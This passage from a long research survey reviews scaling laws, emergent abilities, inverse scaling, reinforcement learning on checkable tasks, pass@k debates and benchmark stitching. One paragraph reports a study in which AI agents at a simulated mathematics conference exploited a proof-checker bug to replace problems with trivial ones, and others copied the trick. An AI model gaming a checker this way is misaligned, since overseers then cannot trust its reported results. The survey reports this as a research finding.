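The corrected Chinchilla formula, which separates out the loss that no model can remove, implies that ten times the compute removes about 34% of the avoidable loss in text. This is close to the figures for mathematics and tiny images. Text seems to improve far more slowly than anything else in the results of Henighan and colleagues, but they fitted its curve to the whole loss because even OpenAI's largest language models of the time gave no usable estimate of the unavoidable part. The two experiments used different text and training recipes, so the match may be partly luck, but it removes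 the main reason for thinking that language improves unusually slowly.

The image rows show why an exponent shouldn't be treated as the growth rate of a mental faculty. All three use the same collection of photographs, yet the exponent is nearly twice as large at 8×8 pixels as at 32×32. Because the exponent depends so much on image resolution, vision has no single exponent to compare with the one for mathematics.

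Later work helps explain where the exponents come from. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of models they trained on two collections of text. It covers only the case where data limits performance, but it suggests that different kinds of data have different exponents because their statistical structure differs.

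Developers can also change how fast a skill improves with more data by changing the other material in the training mix. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits the loss of many models whose weights anyone can download, separately for each domain. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the exponent for data, which sets how fast loss falls as data grows, depended on the mixture of domains in pretraining.

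Smooth curves also appear for tasks far from the usual benchmarks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) measured loss at predicting people's behaviour in psychology experiments, their answers to a survey of values, and changes over time. Loss fell steadily on all three as training compute rose from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. But the models were too weak for the paper to establish whether lower loss made them more useful for social research.

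### Knowledge and reasoning

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best balance between model size and data depends on the skill. They used nine compute budgets, models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and 19 datasets that tested either factual knowledge or programming, which they used as a proxy for reasoning. For each budget and skill, they looked for the model size that performed best. Knowledge questions favoured a larger model trained on less text than was best for general text, while programming favoured a smaller model trained on more.

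Their usual training mix held almost three times as much factual material as code, which might have caused the difference. So they trained more models on mixes with between 11% and over 80% code, and others with between 22% and 85% factual material. The best model size for a skill grew with that skill's share of the mix, but at equal shares knowledge still needed more parameters than code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress. A programming language's syntax rules apply to every program written in it, for example, but knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help a model learn the capital of Chad.

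*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It describes models trained on random strings of zeros and ones, which have no pattern and can only be memorised. How much a model could memorise depended mainly on its number of parameters, and larger models also memorised faster.

Roberts and colleagues showed which resource helps each skill most, but they did not compare how fast the two skills improve per unit of compute. They ran the experiments with altered data mixes only at their smallest budget, about 1/100,000 of the compute Chinchilla used.

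Two other studies compare the gains from size more directly. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) separates the knowledge a model retrieves from the adjustment reasoning then makes to its answer. Knowledge kept improving as models grew. Reasoning improved up to about 8 billion parameters, mostly because the models overthought less, and then gained little. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports a sharper trade-off in Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes. Larger models memorised the same new data faster but were slower to generalise it correctly to related categories. That result covers only the first thousand steps of further training, so it reflects how fast the models learn early on, not the level they finally reach.

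Together these studies are fairly good evidence that adding parameters improves factual recall more than reasoning. They don't show that reasoning improves slowly overall, since developers have other ways to improve it.

### Skills estimated from public models

Few groups can afford to train hundreds of models, so Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about 100 models that others had already trained. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different quality. Ruan therefore summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks as a few underlying abilities and assumed that developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. An S-shaped curve then links the abilities to the score on a new task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model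 evaluations* (2026) notes that three abilities worked best, the same number that Ryan Burnell and his co-authors had found by factor analysis in 2023.

*Sloth* (2024) estimates such hidden skills from a model's parameter count and training data. It shares information across benchmarks and model families, so it can predict the scores of a larger model that has not yet been trained. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that is more than three-quarters blank. According to the paper, Ruan's approach is better suited than its own to the harder problem of predicting a model stronger than any yet tested.

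The largest of these analyses shows most clearly that knowledge and mathematics improve at different speeds. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of models released from 2022 to 2026. At each level of compute or size, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, rather than the average. The table gives their estimates for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period. MATH Level 5 consists of hard competition problems, and MMLU-Pro relies heavily on knowledge.

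| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Models of the same size went from failing nearly all the mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them, while their gain on the knowledge exam was less than half as large. Much of the difference probably comes from post-training, since models fresh from pretraining were already close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro but far behind in mathematics. Some of the improvement in mathematics could come from models having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics contest, though they couldn't rule out a small effect.

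Larger models still did better at mathematics, although training methods raised the scores of models of a given size. In the same analysis, the estimated benefit of a larger model among the latest releases was greater in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, measured in log-odds, a scale that allows for the ceiling at 100%.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models and split each benchmark score into a general factor and a remainder specific to that benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. It raised the remainder for MMLU-Pro by a further 0.52, but had almost no effect on the remainders for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA (0.07) and BBH (−0.05). Reasoning scores also depend on the general factor, which rose strongly with size. So although Hardy and colleagues present these results as evidence of diminishing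 returns to size in complex reasoning, they are better evidence that knowledge gets an extra benefit from size than that reasoning gets none.

This analysis relied heavily on the same public leaderboard as Zhang and colleagues did, so it isn't fully independent support for their results. The leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, covered only open models, so neither analysis establishes how knowledge and reasoning grow in the leading commercial systems.

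### Smooth loss and sudden jumps in test scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one "not present in smaller models" but "present in larger models". Scores stay near random guessing until the model reaches a certain size, then climb steeply. Wei and colleagues held that nobody could have predicted such a jump by extrapolating from small models. If so, a smooth fall in loss would be a poor guide to when any particular ability would arrive.

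Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule creates the jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it has the same, independent chance of success on each. Its chance of completing the task is then the chance per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
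| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. As its accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, the model still fails the task nearly every time, so a tester who marks only the final answer sees almost no improvement. When accuracy per step then rises from 80% to 95%, the score on the whole task jumps from 11% to 60%. A tester who gave credit for each correct step would have seen a steady rise throughout. Real steps aren't independent, since a model may notice an error and repair it, but the calculation shows how a smooth improvement can look sudden.

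Later work has supported Schaeffer's explanation for some abilities. Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve and could be predicted from small models. Some abilities may also be present before ordinary tests detect them. According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that further training on a task can bring out abilities that smaller models already have but cannot otherwise use.

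But the scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models acquire some abilities abruptly, at random points in training, while their overall loss falls smoothly. A theory from Eric Michaud and colleagues could explain both facts. In this theory, a model learns many small skills and picks up each one suddenly. If it learns thousands of them at different times, its overall performance improves smoothly because each skill adds only a little.

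Individual tasks don't usually improve smoothly either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined results from two earlier projects and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law. Scores could jump, fall and recover, or show no trend, and changing the pretraining text or the text used to measure loss could alter the pattern. Schaeffer was therefore partly right. A near-zero score on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence that an ability isn't growing, but a smooth loss curve doesn't show when the score will rise.

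### Tasks that got worse with size

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in a public contest and published them in 2023. In one task, called hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and judges whether it was worth taking given the odds. Larger models increasingly judged the bet by whether the person won. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the new model reversed this trend.

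Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models, but only on a minority of tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it in 4% to 11% of the problems in the benchmarks it examined. On those 115 problems, small models averaged 66% and large ones 42%. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the problems were selected for the large models' worse performance on them. As the title indicates, requiring short answers changed the ranking, which suggests that the large models did worse partly because their answers were too long.

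*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger models that handle both images and text. The smaller model did better in a minority of comparisons, mostly in spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception and some science topics. The study then retested 375 of these cases with both models reasoning step by step before answering. The smaller model's typical lead disappeared, and the larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, but the smaller model kept a clear advantage in about a quarter of them. The larger models evidently had some of the missing ability but did not use it when they answered immediately. Size may not be the cause of the smaller models' remaining advantages, because these were open models whose developers may have trained the larger ones on different data.

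Given the history of hindsight neglect, it is risky to extrapolate a downward trend very far. The ten-step task is a reason for the same caution about a flat trend.

### Where people would be on the curve

No point on a loss curve marks human ability. The lowest loss in the formula, E, is that of an ideal predictor of the text, and no person comes close to that. People rarely practise guessing the next token, and a physicist who can solve a hard problem may be poor at guessing how a stranger's email continues. A low loss also doesn't always mean correct answers, because a model has to reproduce a weak student's mistakes to predict that student's exam script.

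E isn't a ceiling at the human level, because text also records things that its writers couldn't have worked out by thinking. A chemist who writes down a melting point may have measured it, and a model that could predict the number before reading it would contain knowledge that the chemist could get only by measuring. The formula doesn't show whether pretraining on a realistic amount of text can produce much knowledge of this kind.

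Even the floor is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82. The difference is more than twice the reduction in loss that Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute. Both estimates also depend on the formula holding for models far larger than those in the experiment. Genewein and colleagues regard scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

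In one narrow domain, predicting photographs reduced to 8×8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters came close to the lowest possible error. A person guessing those pixels one by one would surely do far worse, but that doesn't show that the models could recognise what was in an ordinary photograph as well as a person can.

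## Experiments on learning beyond human examples

An experiment with weak chess players shows that a model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them, though only under certain conditions. This may seem impossible, because the best possible predictor of bad players' moves will also play badly.

### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on text transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The models were given neither a view of the board nor the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at reduced strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

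The results depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program draws the next token from the model's probabilities unchanged, so it blunders about as often as the players in the data did. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already most likely. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

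Suppose the players in the data find the best move in some position 40% of the time. In one case, they spread their errors evenly over six other moves, at 10% each. In the other, 50% of them make the same tempting blunder and 10% play a third move. The table gives the chance that the model plays the best move.

| Temperature | Errors spread over six moves | Most errors on one move |
|---|---|---|
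| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the sampling temperature is near zero, the model always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. This removes errors that differ from player to player but reinforces errors that most players share.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, well above any player in their training data. In the 1000 model's games, the lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one bad mistake decides the game, and the low temperature, which works like a vote among players, avoids many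 of those mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best of its sources, because it plays like their average. Lowering the temperature can help even when each source plays part of the game badly. For example, one player might always find the best of ten moves in the opening but move at random in the endgame, while another does the opposite. If the two phases count equally, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. In either phase, the average of the two players gives the best move a probability of 55% and every other move 5%, so an imitator at a temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely move, is right every time.

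The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players made less varied mistakes than weaker players do. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Their data fit this explanation, since players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. But they compared only three models, and most positions after the opening occur too rarely to measure how much the moves vary. If the explanation is right, voting should help less as the players get stronger, because strong players are more likely to share the errors they still make.

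The experiment therefore refutes the simplest argument for a cap, but gives little reason to expect superhuman play from imitation alone. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A model needs some signal other than popularity to favour a good move that hardly anyone plays.

### Learning from a marker instead of an example

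Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides such a signal. A program checks each answer and usually gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each question. Suppose it makes 16 and gets 4 right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right attempts a score of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. It then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely.

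The procedure involves no human level, but it depends heavily on the model's starting ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0, every attempt scores 0, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will include a success it can learn from.

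### An S-shaped curve and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) measuring what developers get from more of this training. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back from the same collection. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

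R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. With an invented starting score of 0.21 and a B of 2, the score would be 0.41 at C_mid, 0.57 at three times that compute and 0.606 at ten times. Any further compute could add at most 0.004.

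When fitted to the first half of a run, the curve closely predicted the second half, even in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of the best recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe, though. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did training on more problems at once. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. A developer who reaches one of these ceilings can often change the model or recipe and make further progress, and none of the ceilings corresponds to the level of human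 mathematicians.

When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, both scores followed predictable curves. Later work found that scores outside mathematics were less predictable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the S-curve and a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both curves fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but not for coding and planning.

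The early part of a training run may not show whether a ceiling is near. Cheng and colleagues used far shorter runs than the longest one by Khatri and colleagues, but tested their models on kinds of problems outside the training data, which is closer to what a user cares about.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a measure called pass@k to distinguish these cases in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

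Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a hypothetical test might have two equally common kinds of problem. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves the first kind in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first kind in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

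| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base model was also already reasonably likely to produce the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more efficient within the limits of its base model and may even narrow what it can do.

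A model with 128 attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Their comparison is therefore convincing for the models they examined.

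The main reply came the same year from Mingjie Liu and colleagues, whose ProRL project trained a model for much longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a mix of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours, and found strategies beyond those of its base model. On this view, the training that Yue and colleagues tested was too short and too narrow.

Evidence from 2026 supports each side in different circumstances. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29, and on average about one attempt in four was correct. For problems this easy, training made an existing ability more reliable. The study also found that short training mostly taught the model to format its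 answers properly, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues found mixed results on harder problems. In mathematics, their trained models usually had higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024 than the base models, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, training one model on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model could therefore solve more problems when given many attempts, even in a subject it hadn't trained on.

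They also compared the model's strategies before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per problem on average, 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. In one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of its 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used these strategies. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the set of problems it solves in a fixed number of attempts.

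A model may need outside help to learn to solve problems that its base version can't. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, or solved only after many. In each of three rounds, they gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five base models, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. A few examples were enough to get the training started on harder problems. But those examples came from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't show a model surpassing everyone it learned from.

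The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rough consensus, consistent with these results, that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. The dispute is also partly about what counts as "already in the base model", which is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts. An ability that appears once in a million attempts is useless in practice until training makes it common.

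The dispute matters less than it seems to for whether machines can pass the human level. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit is what the base model can occasionally produce, which need not be limited to what the people who wrote its training text could do. If a base model very rarely found a proof that no mathematician had found, and a program could check that it was correct, training could make the model find such proofs more often. The experiments don't show how often this happens, since nearly all of them used small open models on problems that people had already solved.

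### Spending more computation on each answer

A developer can also improve answers without any further training, by letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts. More attempts have a simple formula behind them. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, the chance of solving it at least once is 40% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100, but more attempts don't help if the success rate is zero.

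On BoxNet, the base model solved 3.8% of problems on the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, but it solved only 34%. It must have had almost no chance of solving most of the rest. Accuracy levels off once the model has solved the problems on which each attempt had a small chance of success.

The user also needs a way to pick out the right attempt. A program that checks proofs can do this, which gives the user the full benefit of pass@k. Without a checker, a common method is to choose the model's most frequent answer. This has the same weakness as the vote among chess players, because if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts only make that answer more certain to be chosen.

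Longer reasoning can help in ways that separate attempts can't, because a model can notice errors and build on intermediate results. But Genewein and colleagues expect performance to level off fairly quickly as today's models use more compute on an answer, and they doubt that the extra compute alone could take a human-level system to superintelligence.

Longer reasoning sometimes makes a model's answers worse. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which the accuracy of leading models fell as they reasoned for longer. In one, models had to count a few objects when the question included irrelevant numbers, and some became more distracted the more they wrote. Other tasks contained misleading patterns in data, or many constraints to keep track of at once. Newer models may have overcome these failures, but the results show that accuracy doesn't always rise with inference compute.

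Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which a model uses a lot of compute to produce unusually good answers, then trains on them so that it learns to produce them directly. The program AlphaZero improved at board games this way. But repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make its performance level off or even decline. The loop needs a way to tell which answers are better, which is far easier in some subjects than in others.

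### Why checkable subjects pull ahead

The main proposed explanation for the uneven profile of machine abilities is that programs can mark answers in some fields but not in others. If a program can mark the answers, a developer can train a model on millions of its own attempts, select the best of many answers when the model is used, and turn the selected answers into new training data. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on human examples and human ratings, which are slower to collect and include the judges' mistakes. Models should therefore improve faster at mathematics and coding than at choosing a research question or judging an argument.

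The pattern broadly fits. Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement than at coding, though that doesn't necessarily mean their judgement is improving more slowly. Open models of a given size gained far more in competition mathematics than on a knowledge exam, probably in large part because of post-training. Gains in subjects with checkable answers also don't reliably spread to other subjects. After Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, one improved on many tasks outside mathematics while the other got worse on them.

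But subjects differ in more than how easily answers can be checked. A developer who sells a coding assistant has commercial reasons to collect more code and examples of good programming. Tasks that need judgement often take longer, and people leave fewer written records of how they did them.

Some abilities have improved without automatic grading. Reading and writing rose to full marks on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, though no program can decide whether an essay is good. Other abilities remain poor even though they are easy to check, such as long-term memory, which a model with fixed weights cannot have, and loading a simulated washing machine.

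Checkable results therefore seem to help most when the model already succeeds now and then, attempts use few resources, and the model's design is capable of the skill. ARC-AGI-3 met all three conditions by the summer of 2026. Its games are easy to score and quick to play, and scores rose steeply once the best models could finish some levels. The laundry task failed at least the first condition, because the robot never succeeded and training therefore had no successes to reinforce.

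Gaps in the training data can also make a model's abilities uneven, even when the tasks are equally easy to check. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled puzzles it had never seen. But it failed on a puzzle one move from completion, and when given a finished puzzle, it kept moving tiles until it made an illegal move. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

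The model failed on easy puzzles because random scrambling almost never produces them. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data contained practically none. The failure looks strange because people learn the easy cases first, and a person who can solve a hard puzzle can always solve an easy one. The model had learned by copying solutions, and it was good where it had seen many similar ones. Every puzzle was equally checkable, so differences in checkability don't explain the failure. Bhatia's model is tiny, and the developers of large models can add missing cases once they notice them. Still, the experiment shows that some of the unevenness within a subject probably has nothing to do with rewards.

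A flawed checker can also mislead the training, which rewards whatever the checker accepts. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and organised a boycott. A human expert may catch such cheating on problems that people can solve, but it is harder to catch when nobody knows what a right answer would look like. Faster progress on checkable tasks above the human level would therefore depend on checkers without exploitable mistakes.

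### A model that had never read Newton

Even a perfect checker can only mark answers to questions that someone has posed, in terms that someone has defined. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that reliance on human concepts could limit AI much more deeply, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have extracted from the world and put into words, such as force or gene. They may be able to recombine these concepts with great skill and still be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Lerchner himself makes the stronger claim that computation alone can't discover such concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality.

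The report illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. Genewein and colleagues think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If so, rapid progress on current tests may reflect mastery of what people already understand, and progress could slow sharply beyond that.

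They are probably right that the model would fail to arrive at quantum mechanics, but that failure would show less than it seems to. No person in 1680 could have worked it out either. Physicists developed the theory after measuring how hot objects glow and which colours of light atoms emit, and nobody had made those measurements in Newton's day. The model would lack evidence as well as concepts, and the thought experiment can't show which of these caused the failure. It also compares one model with the work of a whole civilisation over more than two centuries.

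A fairer test would require a smaller step from the available evidence. Johannes Kepler published his laws of planetary motion decades before Newton explained them by gravity, so a model given Kepler's results and no later physics could try to find the explanation. Far less writing survives from that period than a modern model trains on, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A later cut-off would provide more text and still leave other discoveries to test. Researchers would have to remove every modern preface, footnote and misdated page, since any one of them could reveal the answer.

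Existing experiments test the hypothesis only indirectly. After reinforcement learning, a model used binary search, which was absent from the base model's sampled answers, but programmers have known the method for decades. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play without studying human games, but the rules of Go fully specified the environment in which it practised. The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the barrier, although a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. These results leave open whether an AI system can form a basic scientific concept from raw observations.

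Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as an open question and suggest that future systems could get past it by learning from sensor data and their own experiments instead of mainly from human descriptions. Lerchner makes the stronger claim that only a being with experiences can form new concepts. If that is true, sensors and experiments won't be enough unless the machine has experiences too. The weaker claim, that models trained mostly on text lack the right kind of contact with the world, is easier to defend and test.

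Learning from the world would also involve delays. A machine may propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an hour, but cells still take days to grow, and chemical reactions take time too. Genewein and colleagues think this could limit the growth of machine intelligence to the pace of experimental science. People face the same waits, so these delays would slow a machine's progress without stopping it at the human level.

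The report also suggests that a very large group of human-level systems might become superintelligent together even if no single system passed the barrier. That is plausible for work that needs only existing concepts, where speed, memory and numbers could let the group outperform any human organisation. It is less convincing for discoveries that need a new concept, because if one system can't form the concept, a million copies of it may not be able to either.

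## Composite benchmark scores over time and what drives them

Training experiments isolate one cause of improvement at a time, mostly in small open models. Researchers have to track benchmark scores across several years of releases to measure how fast the leading systems improve, but few benchmarks stay useful that long.

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

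The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Errors in a test can lower models' scores, so the update may explain some of the rise. If errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in FrontierMath overall, the update could explain less than half of the rise.

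Even a test without errors would have been informative only briefly, because every model scored close to zero in July 2025 and the best scored close to the maximum by September 2026.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine short-lived tests into one long record, a method known as benchmark stitching. They give each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

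score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that level score near 0%, and models far above it score near 100%. The curve is steeper when the questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

Suppose there are three models and two tests, with invented scores. The old model took only the easy test, the new model took only the hard one, and the middle model took both. For simplicity, both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

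The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. The middle model scored 88%, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so its ability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3, 1 unit above the middle model's ability. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, so its ability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4.

| Model | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
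|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| New | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

The method can compare the old and new models even though they never took the same test. It also shows how a single test can mislead. Each model is 2 units better than the last, but progress seems to slow down on the easy test, where the gains are 38 points and then 10, and to speed up on the hard test, where they are 22 points and then 46.

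The comparison depends heavily on the middle model. If its developer had trained it on problems similar to those in the hard test and it had scored 50% on that test, the test's estimated difficulty would be 2 instead of 3. The new model's estimated ability would then drop from 4 to 3, even though its score hadn't changed. Real analyses reduce this problem by using many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

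The scale's zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The hardest tests then appeared well beyond any model. Ho and colleagues warned that the method probably overestimated how hard these tests were, because nearly all the scores were on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in ability barely changes the score.

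### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023

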